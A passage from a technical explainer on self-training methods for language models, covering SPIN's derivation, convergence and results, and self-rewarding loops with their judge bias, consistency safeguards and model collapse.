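This objective has no upper limit, since doubling every score also doubles the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the logistic loss of the gap, $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, which equals the $-\log \sigma(z)$ in DPO. This loss flattens out once the gap is wide, so pushing the scores further apart reduces it very little.

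The opponent then has to improve. Its next version should write answers that score highly under $f_{t+1}$, with a penalty for moving away from the previous checkpoint:

$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p}\, f_{t+1}(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\theta_t})$$

This is the RLHF objective with the score in place of the reward, the previous checkpoint in place of the SFT checkpoint, and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. It has the same kind of exact solution:

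$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda}$$

So far, each round needs two training jobs, one for the scoring function and one for the new model. Chen and colleagues merge them by restricting which scoring functions the main player may use. They allow only functions of the form

$$f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is a language model. When this goes into the exact solution, the exponential cancels the logarithm, the old checkpoint cancels too, and only $p_\theta$ remains. The model inside the best scoring function is therefore already the best next opponent. Substituting the same expression into the main player's loss gives the SPIN loss:

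$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta, \theta_t) = \mathbb{E}\; \ell\!\left( \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)} \right)$$

In each round, the opponent writes one answer per prompt, and training minimises this loss. The resulting model becomes the opponent for the next round and writes new answers to the prompts.

### How SPIN differs from DPO and adversarial networks

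Because the expression matches the DPO loss, developers can run SPIN with software written for DPO. The toolkit described in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) does this by freezing the reference model during each round and then replacing it with the newly trained model.

DPO assumes that someone compared the two answers in each pair and that the label reflects their quality, while SPIN labels answers only by where they came from. If the model writes a better answer than the demonstration, SPIN still trains the model to avoid it. DPO also fits a given set of comparisons in one run, while SPIN needs several rounds because the answers to reject change as the model improves. The resemblance between the two methods also depends on the choice of loss, since SPIN's theory permits others, such as the hinge loss.

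*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) has a similar name but describes a different method, which uses a separate preference model to compare the language model's answers.

SPIN's two players also resemble those of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator learns to distinguish generated samples from real data and a generator learns to produce samples it can't tell apart from real data. The main player's simple objective above is essentially that of the Wasserstein GAN, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference in average score that any function in a restricted family gives them. With a general loss, SPIN's objective is close to that of the relativistic GAN, whose discriminator compares real and generated samples instead of judging each alone.

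GANs and generative adversarial imitation learning, an older method for copying behaviour from demonstrations, both train two networks, a generator and a discriminator. SPIN needs only one language model at two points in its training. Its discriminator is a comparison between the new checkpoint and the old one, so training the discriminator also produces the next generator. GAN training can break down when the discriminator becomes much better than the generator, but SPIN has no separate generator that could fall behind within a round.

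The term self-play comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. SPIN is less like these programs than the name suggests, because it always treats the demonstration as better than the model's own answer. The model therefore cannot learn that some other answer is better. In Go, the rules determine the winner, so a program can discover moves that no person has ever played and still learn that they are good.

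### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about repeated rounds. Theorem 5.2 concerns the fixed point. It assumes that the loss $\ell$ is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. Under these assumptions:

- If the opponent already matches $p_{\text{data}}$, no model has a lower loss than the opponent itself, whatever the value of $\lambda$.
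- If the opponent does not match $p_{\text{data}}$, there is some value of $\lambda$ at which another model has a lower loss.

The proof of the first part relies on symmetry. When the opponent's answers and the demonstrations come from the same distribution, any two answers are equally likely to appear in either order. A model that widens the score gap in one order narrows it equally in the other. Because the loss is convex, the narrowing raises the loss at least as much as the widening lowers it, so a gap of zero gives the lowest average loss. For the logistic loss, that minimum is 0.693.

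For the second part, Chen and colleagues substitute $p_{\text{data}}$ for the new model in the loss and increase $\lambda$ from zero. The loss initially falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the KL divergences between the data and the opponent in both directions. That sum is zero only when the two distributions match.

Theorem 5.4 gives the size of each step. It assumes the logistic loss, a model flexible enough to represent the updated distribution, and training that reaches the exact global minimum. The next model is then

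$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\lambda}$$

An answer gets a larger weight if it is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's output, and a smaller weight if the model overuses it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The demonstrations give A 80% of the time, the starting model gives it 20% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 2. The ratio of data to model is 4 for A and 0.25 for B, and the power $1/\lambda$ takes square roots, giving 2 and 0.5. The new weights are $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ for A and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ for B, so the new model gives each answer half the time. Two more rounds bring A close to its share in the data:

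| Round | Opponent's probability of A | Lowest possible loss | New model's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.374 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.597 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.670 | 0.74 |

As the opponent's answers become harder to tell from the demonstrations, the lowest possible loss rises toward 0.693, the loss of a model that can only guess. The signal for improvement also weakens, which *Triplets Better than Pairs* later identified as a cause of unstable training.

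### How large a step the model should take

Training may not reach a fixed point even if one exists. Chen and colleagues conclude from Theorem 5.4 that SPIN naturally converges to $p_{\text{data}}$, but their formula implies this only for some values of $\lambda$. Their paper doesn't include the calculation that shows this, which takes only a few lines.

Let $d_t$ be the gap in log-odds between the data and the model, for two answers A and B:

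$$d_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(A)}{p_{\text{data}}(B)} - \log \frac{p_{\theta_t}(A)}{p_{\theta_t}(B)}$$

In Theorem 5.4, the model's log-odds increase by $d_t/\lambda$ in each round. The remaining gap is therefore

$$d_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) d_t$$

With more than two answers, the same factor applies to every pair. The gap shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda$ to be greater than 1/2. Starting again from 0.2 with a target of 0.8, exact minimisation gives:

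| $\lambda$ | Gap multiplied by | Probability of A after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50, 0.67, 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.91, 0.75, 0.82 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.98, 0.20, 0.98 |
| 0.1 | −9 | almost 1, almost 0, almost 1 |

Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the first three rounds and to 5.0 for the last. At 0.1, exact minimisation would multiply the gap by nine in each round and reverse its direction. After one round, the model would give B about four times in a trillion. After two, the probability of A would be about $10^{-97}$. The data distribution is still a fixed point, but any model that differs from it even slightly would move further away.

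The trained models improved, so training must have stopped well short of the exact minimum. If a round covers only a share $s$ of the distance in log-odds to the minimum, the gap between the model and the data changes by a factor of $1 - s/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, any share below 20% brings the model closer to the data, and a share of 5% halves the gap, as exact minimisation does when $\lambda$ is 2. In practice, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data) affect the step at least as much as $\lambda$ does.

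The published settings allow only small changes to each parameter. In the first round, 50,000 pairs in batches of 64 make about 780 steps per epoch, or 1,560 over two epochs. Chen and colleagues used the RMSProp optimiser with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. RMSProp divides each gradient by its recent size, so a parameter typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and by less than 0.001 over the whole round.

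Early stopping is also necessary because real data differs from the two-answer example. Each prompt has one demonstration and one rejected answer, both usually long and unique. A large model can learn to separate the two answers in every pair, and it can then always lower the loss by separating them further. The loss on a finite dataset may therefore have no minimum for any value of $\lambda$.

Raising $\lambda$ to 5.0 limits the step in another way. Each pair's effect on the update is weighted by $\sigma(-\lambda\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much the model has already widened the difference between the two log-ratios. The weight starts at 0.5. When $\Delta$ reaches 1, the weight is still 0.475 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 0.007 if $\lambda$ is 5. In a 100-token answer, raising the probability of each token by only 1% is enough to bring $\Delta$ to 1. In the last round, therefore, a pair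 almost stops influencing the model soon after the model begins to separate the pair's two answers.

Longer training within a round does not seem to have carried the model far past the data distribution, which would be expected to lower its benchmark scores. When Chen and colleagues continued the first round for more epochs, the benchmark average rose mainly during the first two, then stayed roughly level. It also stayed below what a second round achieved, so new answers from a better opponent were more useful than more training on the old ones.

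### Results on the leaderboard

The experiment started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, which Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from the same set, so SPIN reused demonstrations from the model's earlier training data. Four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including about six hours to generate the answers.

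They tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged scores on MMLU and five other benchmarks. ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has school maths problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene. The table also includes two comparison models that started from the same checkpoint. One was trained for another epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k, and the other was trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4.

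| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more SFT epoch | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
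| SPIN, round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain. Over the four rounds, scores rose by 12.2 points on GSM8K, 11.2 on TruthfulQA, 5.5 on ARC, and 2.7 on HellaSwag, but fell slightly on Winogrande and MMLU.

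The fall of 0.9 points on MMLU is not surprising, because the model had already seen the demonstrations and its own rejected answers contained no new facts. SPIN probably made existing abilities, such as working through a maths problem in steps, easier to use. The rise on TruthfulQA could partly reflect a change in tone. The benchmark measures how much probability a model gives to true statements relative to false ones, and many UltraChat answers are cautious, like the one about Southampton.

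Gains on other tests were smaller. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds. Accuracy on questions about cause and effect rose from 56.2% to 59.4%, but accuracy on questions about sports fell from 96.0% to 94.4%.

### Why more SFT did not do the same

The extra epoch of SFT lowered the average by 0.9 points, while the first round of SPIN raised it by 2.7. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on all of UltraChat200k for three epochs and found that the second and third added less than a point. SPIN improved as the number of pairs grew from 14,000 to 50,000.

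The difference is harder to explain than it first appears. At the start of a round, the model and the opponent are identical, and the gradient of the SPIN loss is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

The $y'$ term averages to zero, for the same reason that training a model on its own samples doesn't change it on average. This leaves the SFT gradient multiplied by $\lambda/2$, so with unlimited samples, SPIN's first step would point in the same direction as another step of SFT.

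The two methods diverge after that. SPIN gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates, so it does not raise the probability of a demonstration indefinitely. As the model moves away from the opponent, the effects of the rejected answers no longer cancel on average, and training lowers the probability of specific mistakes. With one sampled answer per prompt, these effects do not cancel perfectly even at the start. SPIN's very small learning rate may also have protected abilities that the extra SFT epoch damaged. An epoch of SFT at SPIN's learning rate would help separate these explanations.

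### Comparison with preference labels

DPO with GPT-4's labels reached an average of 61.31, slightly above SPIN's first round and below its second. SPIN therefore used no such labels to match a method that needed 62,000 of them. The two methods finished with almost the same score on TruthfulQA, and most of SPIN's lead in the final average came from GSM8K and ARC.

The model could still learn from the preference labels after SPIN. When Chen and colleagues applied DPO to the model from the fourth round, its average score rose from 63.16 to 64.05. It gained another 5.2 points on TruthfulQA and 4.3 on Winogrande but lost 1.0 on GSM8K. SPIN can therefore serve as a step between SFT and preference training, as Chen and colleagues propose.

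### Had the model reached the data distribution?

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit, as their theory predicts. But they also made the training steps smaller by cutting the peak learning rate to a fifth for the third and fourth rounds and making $\lambda$ fifty times as large for the fourth. These changes would have reduced the gains in those rounds even if the model had still been far from matching the data.

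The paper's printed examples show that the model's answers still differed from the demonstrations. One prompt asks how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration says it can't provide current figures and recommends official statistics. After three rounds, the model also begins by saying it lacks access to recent data, but it then cites a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC and forecasts annual growth of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for the south-east of England. Nothing in the prompt or the demonstration supports these numbers. The model had learned the disclaimer but still gave exact figures, which was the original problem in the Southampton answer.

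Another example shows a clearer improvement. The prompt contains two sentences about a sign-in desk and a lecture hall in Bonn, and the task is to decide whether the two addresses are the same place. The SFT checkpoint answers yes. After one round, the model still answers yes and adds an invented history of the building. After two and three rounds, it correctly answers no.

### Two opponents instead of one

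The published algorithm trains only against answers from the latest opponent. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues also kept the answers from the round before, so from the second round onwards the model trained on 100,000 pairs. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noted this difference in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, pointing out that the rejected answers then come from a mixture of two checkpoints, while the loss uses only the latest one as its reference.

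Under the assumptions of Theorem 5.4, the ratio in the update would have the mixture in its denominator instead of the latest model. In the example with $\lambda$ at 2, the probability of A would go to 0.50, 0.73 and 0.81, slightly overshooting the target of 0.80 in the third round. With a single opponent, it goes to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.74. Mixing is supposed to make training more stable, but in this idealised setting it makes the updates larger, because the older answers are further from the data. If mixing does help stability, the reason may be that the rejected answers are more varied.

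Alami and colleagues compared training against one opponent and against two on gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They used a variant of SPIN with an additional pull towards the original model. With two opponents, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 to 47.60 between the first and third rounds. With one, it stayed between 46.5 and 46.7. More than half of the final difference came from GSM8K. The two set-ups should have been identical in the first round, when no earlier opponent existed, but their GSM8K scores already differed by 1.1 points. Random variation could therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the later 3.1-point difference on GSM8K.

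Other details make the original results difficult to reproduce exactly. The paper gives two epochs per round, but the official code defaults to three. In April 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the datasets they had posted with the code were incorrect and replaced them. Hugging Face has since updated the starting checkpoint. Scores also vary between versions of the evaluation software, although Chen and colleagues expect the trend to be the same.

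### The ceiling set by the demonstrations

By Theorem 5.2, SPIN can at best match the demonstrations, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A model at the fixed point also reproduces their mistakes, so if one in ten demonstrations contains a mistake, one in ten of the model's answers will contain such a mistake too. A preference method could in principle learn to choose the nine without mistakes, but SPIN treats all ten as equally good.

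Chen and colleagues suggest that a target that changes during training could raise the ceiling. The open-source training library verl includes an example, a SPIN recipe in which the model writes several answers to a maths problem and a rule decides which is better. The preferred answer then replaces the demonstration. This removes the limit that the demonstrations impose, but the training is then anchored by the rule instead of the demonstrations, or by a reward model if developers use one to choose between the answers.

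The ceiling in the original experiment was probably quite high for a 7-billion-parameter model, because the demonstrations that Chen and colleagues call human data came from OpenAI's models. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe making UltraChat, the larger collection behind UltraChat200k, by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one playing the user and the other answering. UltraChat has about 1.5 million dialogues and, by design, no questions from real users.

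ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening questions. For one part of the dataset, Ding and colleagues asked it for 30 broad topics, then for 30 to 50 subtopics on each and ten questions on each subtopic. For another part, they had it write instructions about 10,000 passages from the C4 web corpus. The question about the two addresses in Bonn has the format of these examples. As in instruction backtranslation, a model writes an instruction for an existing web text, but here the text is part of the prompt and ChatGPT writes the answer. A model trained on the pair therefore learns to imitate ChatGPT rather than the author of the web page.

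The demonstrations show signs of having come from a chatbot. The answer to a question about Southampton begins by disclaiming access to current data, as chatbots often do but a person would have little reason to. SPIN's main result is therefore a form of distillation, in which a 7-billion-parameter model learns more from a fixed set of ChatGPT answers than SFT alone had taught it. The comparison with DPO is also between two ways of learning from OpenAI's models, since SPIN used answers from ChatGPT and DPO used labels from GPT-4.

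The derivation doesn't depend on who wrote the demonstrations, so SPIN should also work with human answers, but there is little direct evidence. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) tested how well SPIN could make a model write like one particular person, using CMCC and CCAT50, two collections of texts by individual human authors. SPIN's win rate was on average 9.3 points lower than that of DITTO, the paper's own method. DITTO also teaches a model to prefer demonstrations over its own answers, but it keeps the reference model fixed and adds comparisons between answers from different checkpoints.

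The paper suggests that SPIN's design may suit datasets as large as those typical of SFT, whereas the test used only a few texts from each author. This would fit the original results, where SPIN improved as the number of pairs grew. SFT alone was a strong baseline on these texts, with average win rates of 56.78% on CMCC and 73.89% on CCAT50. Comparing SPIN with DITTO doesn't show whether SPIN improved on SFT. Imitating one writer's style is also a different task from answering questions well. A closer test would repeat the original experiment with tens of thousands of answers written by people.

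## From January 2024: loops in which the model judges its own answers

SPIN cannot take a model beyond its demonstrations. Later in January 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop without that limit. The model samples several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and is then trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

In standard RLHF, developers freeze the reward model, so its mistakes limit the language model no matter how long training continues. Yuan and colleagues argued that a language model that judges its own answers can improve as a judge during training. Because scoring an answer is a task that an instruction can describe, a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at scoring, and label the next round's answers more accurately.

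### How a self-rewarding round works

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and two sets of seed data, both from Open Assistant. The first was 3,200 human-written pairs, chosen as in instruction backtranslation. The second set taught the model to judge. Open Assistant's annotators had ranked several answers to each prompt but had not scored them, so a model fine-tuned on the first set wrote a short justification and a score for each answer. The 1,630 evaluations that agreed with the human ranking became the second set. SFT on both sets produced the first model, $M_1$.

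Each later round has four steps:

1. A separate chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. This model never changes.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the scores are averaged. Its instructions offer one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Prompts with tied scores drop out.

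$M_1$ produced 3,964 pairs, which trained $M_2$, and $M_2$ produced the 6,942 pairs that trained $M_3$.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| $M_2$ | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| $M_3$ | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a much stronger reference model than the original AlpacaEval. On this version, the 70B Humpback model scored 10.12%, and the June 2023 release of GPT-4 scored 15.76%. On a set of 256 prompts, GPT-4 rated $M_3$'s answer better than $M_2$'s 47.7% of the time and worse 12.5% of the time. The rest were ties.

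Average answer length more than doubled, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain. The model did not improve similarly on tests with exact answers. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC's harder questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, and stayed level on MMLU. The prompts came from Open Assistant examples, which include little mathematics or reasoning.

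A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), gives better evidence that length is not the whole explanation. It repeated the self-rewarding method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a control on length. Over four rounds, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 22.92% to 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87% and 35.49%, while the average length grew only from 1,899 to 2,005. The paper's own method also has the model judge its own judgments.

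### The anchors that remained

The judge improved from round to round, but most of its gain in accuracy came from human rankings. A model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 ordinary pairs agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding the 1,630 judging examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points. The test set had only 541 examples, so chance could explain some of the gain from self-training.

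The wording of the judging instructions also mattered. One model agreed with people 65.1% of the time when it used Yuan and colleagues' points system, but 26.6% of the time when they gave it the five-level scale from instruction backtranslation.

Claude 2, a separate model, helped decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the latest checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. Without this check, the model being trained might have continued to learn from its own labels after its answers had stopped improving. So although the model judged its own answers during training, the experiment also relied on human rankings, a fixed source of prompts and an outside judge.

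### A target that moves with the model

An idealised version of the loop shows what those outside parts have to prevent. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe self-improvement as reweighting a model's answers by its own scores. With a KL penalty, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_t(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the RLHF solution from the background section, except that both the reference model $p_t$ and the reward $r_t$ now come from the model in training. After $T$ rounds, the scores have added up:

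$$p_T(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

Suppose a prompt has a better and a worse answer, and the model gives the better one 60% of the time. The judge is biased and scores the worse answer 0.05 higher in every round. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. The model gives the better answer 48% of the time after one round, 36% after two, and 25% after three.

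The table compares this with a judge that is right by the same margin and with SPIN's update, which targets a fixed set of demonstrations. For SPIN, $\lambda$ is 2.

| Training signal | Probability of the better answer after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores the worse answer 0.05 higher | 0.48, 0.36, 0.25 | 0 |
| Judge scores the better answer 0.05 higher | 0.71, 0.80, 0.87 | 1 |
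| 90% of demonstrations give the better answer | 0.79, 0.85, 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 25% of demonstrations give the better answer | 0.41, 0.33, 0.29 | 0.25 |

SPIN's steps shrink as the model approaches the data. The judged loop's steps don't shrink in this way, because the judge favours the same answer by the same amount however often the model already gives it. The method is attractive because a correct judge can therefore take the model beyond any set of demonstrations, but a biased judge can eliminate the better answer altogether. SPIN would reproduce wrong demonstrations as faithfully as right ones, but the resulting error rate would not exceed that of the demonstrations.

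The error accumulates because each round uses the previous round's model as the reference for the KL penalty. If every round used the original model instead, the same biased judge would leave the probability at 0.48 however many rounds followed.

A real judge's bias varies. In the simplest theoretical case, the model scores an answer by its log-probability, which *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses as the reward. The update then becomes $p_{t+1} \propto p_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, each round squares the odds. A correct answer that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, but one that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. This loop can therefore make a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right, but it makes the model more confident in its mistakes on the others.

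### How self-bias grows

A judge's preference for its own answers can also grow from round to round. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own answer and the answer's true quality. They tested six models on translation, writing and mathematics. In each round, the model criticised its answer, revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a higher score. The models were not trained between rounds, so their weights stayed the same.

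For translations from Yoruba, scores ran from 0 (perfect) to −25 (many serious errors). A human evaluator scored 50 translations from before and after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, but the translations did not measurably improve.

One sentence describes mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human evaluator scored the translation −11. Two revisions changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but kept the contradiction. GPT-4 then gave the translation a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

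When a model that had the correct translation marked the errors without correcting them, GPT-4 fixed the sentence in two revisions and the human score rose to −1. GPT-4 could evidently correct the errors but not find them by itself.

Xu and colleagues also tested the selection step of a self-rewarding loop. Three open models each wrote between 1 and 32 translations of each sentence and picked the one they scored highest. For LLaMA2-7B, the bias of the chosen translation was 8.75 points with one candidate, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Picking the highest score favours overrated answers as well as good ones, and a larger pool contains more extreme scoring errors. DPO would then train the model to write more answers like the ones chosen.

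These translation figures are probably worse than they would be on easier tasks. The models knew little Yoruba, and outside the human evaluation, an automatic metric was used as a proxy for true quality. Larger models also did better. LLaMA2-70B's bias levelled off after about five rounds of revision, while the bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept getting worse.

### Consistency as a safeguard

Small models showed a similar weakness in actual training. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran self-rewarding loops on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with about 7 billion parameters. They found that models of this size judged poorly when prompted for a score, so they mainly used DPO's implicit reward. This reward is high for answers that training has already made more likely.

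After SFT on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples, Llama-2 had an average accuracy of 49.35 across five question-answering and maths benchmarks, and Llama-3 had 80.24.

| Source of the labels | Llama-2, rounds 1 and 2 | Llama-3, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 48.00, 40.08 | 80.99, 80.71 |
| The model, with a fixed discount on its labels | 48.22, 49.95 | 80.89, 81.29 |
| The model, with CREAM | 48.83, 50.51 | 81.72, 83.37 |
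| An external reward model | 58.86, 59.35 | 83.09, 82.12 |

Llama-2's score fell by more than nine points with the plain loop but rose by ten with labels from an external reward model. That reward model had access to the correct answers for the benchmarks' training questions, so its result is closer to an upper bound than to a realistic alternative.

CREAM tries to detect bad labels without outside help. It ranks each prompt's five answers with both the current checkpoint and the previous one, and measures how far the two rankings agree. The result is a number $C$ between 0 (opposite rankings) and 1 (identical rankings). Training then uses each pair in both orders:

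$$L = C \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C) \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that $y^+$ is better equals $C$. With $C$ at 0.73, Llama-3's value after the first round, the gap in implicit reward should stop growing at about 1, whereas plain DPO would keep widening it.

The plain loop needed some restraint of this kind. After its first round, Llama-3's rankings were negatively correlated with those of the previous checkpoint (−0.22). The two checkpoints agreed on both the best and the worst answer for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from random rankings of five answers.

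CREAM is less selective than its description suggests, because Wang and colleagues average $C$ over all prompts and so discount every pair in a round equally, whether or not its label is reliable. On Llama-2, a fixed discount chosen by hand worked almost as well, so most of the benefit there came from making the labels less confident. On Llama-3, measuring the agreement added another two points.

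Agreement between checkpoints also can't reveal a bias that both share. In the two-answer example, the biased judge ranks the worse answer first in every round, so $C$ is 1 and there is no discount. CREAM can reduce the effect of random errors but not of a constant error.

### The gap between writing and checking

Llama-2's failure fits a broader pattern. Song and colleagues studied how much a model could improve its answers by filtering them itself, before any training. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 82% and the gap is 22 points. If it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be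 zero and there would be nothing to learn from.

They sampled 128 answers to each question from several families of models that had not yet gone through fine-tuning. The results depended heavily on the model and the task:

- On maths problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any method of checking. Llama-2 7B was among them. Among larger models, the gap grew with pre-training compute, when measured as a share of the possible improvement.
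- On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen-2, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that doesn't know a fact has little chance of recognising it.
- On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and its own checking added 17 points. The 7B version gained nothing, although a sudoku is much easier to check than to solve.

Song and colleagues then repeated the process on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every size. This may be because, as in the numerical example, a model that learned perfectly from its 66 accepted answers would write only the kind of answers it accepts. The loop would then stop improving the model, even though 18% of its answers would still contain errors the judge misses.

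The surviving answers also became less varied. Later models were more likely than earlier ones to produce a correct answer when given a few attempts per question, but less likely when given many. The loop had probably removed some rare correct answers that the model failed to identify as correct. Part of the apparent gain in the first round came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put their answers in the format the benchmark required, rather than from better reasoning.

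### Replacing real data and keeping it

Even without a judge, a loop can lose variety through model collapse. Whether and how fast it does so depends on what happens to the original data.

Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a prompt give answer A and 20% give answer B. A model that matches these proportions writes ten answers, and the next model matches the proportions in those ten. If each new batch replaces all earlier data, the probability of A averaged over many runs stays at 0.80, but each run drifts at random until one answer disappears. The expected value of $p(1-p)$, a measure of variety, falls by 10% per round, so only 0.5% of it is left after 50 rounds. Eventually, 80% of runs produce only A and the rest only B. Larger batches slow the loss of variety but do not stop it.

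If half of each round's training data comes from the original demonstrations, every round pulls the model halfway back towards 0.80, and in the long run its probability of A typically stays within about 0.07 of that figure. With only a tenth of the data from demonstrations, the typical error is about 0.22.

Real data also limits the effect of a biased judge. In the earlier example, the judge's bias eventually reduced the probability of the better answer from 0.60 to zero. If half of each round's training data were demonstrations that gave the better answer 60% of the time, that probability would stop falling at 0.48.

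Instruction backtranslation uses human text in every round, whereas the self-rewarding experiments used their seed demonstrations only at the start, so those demonstrations could influence later rounds only through the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues trained $M_2$ and $M_3$ only on pairs of the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues also used the demonstrations only once, although their general formula includes a term for them in every round.

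### Loops that start without data

Some later methods use no seed data and train on problems that a model writes. The strongest results in favour of self-generated training come from this group, but its methods differ in how they decide whether an answer is right.

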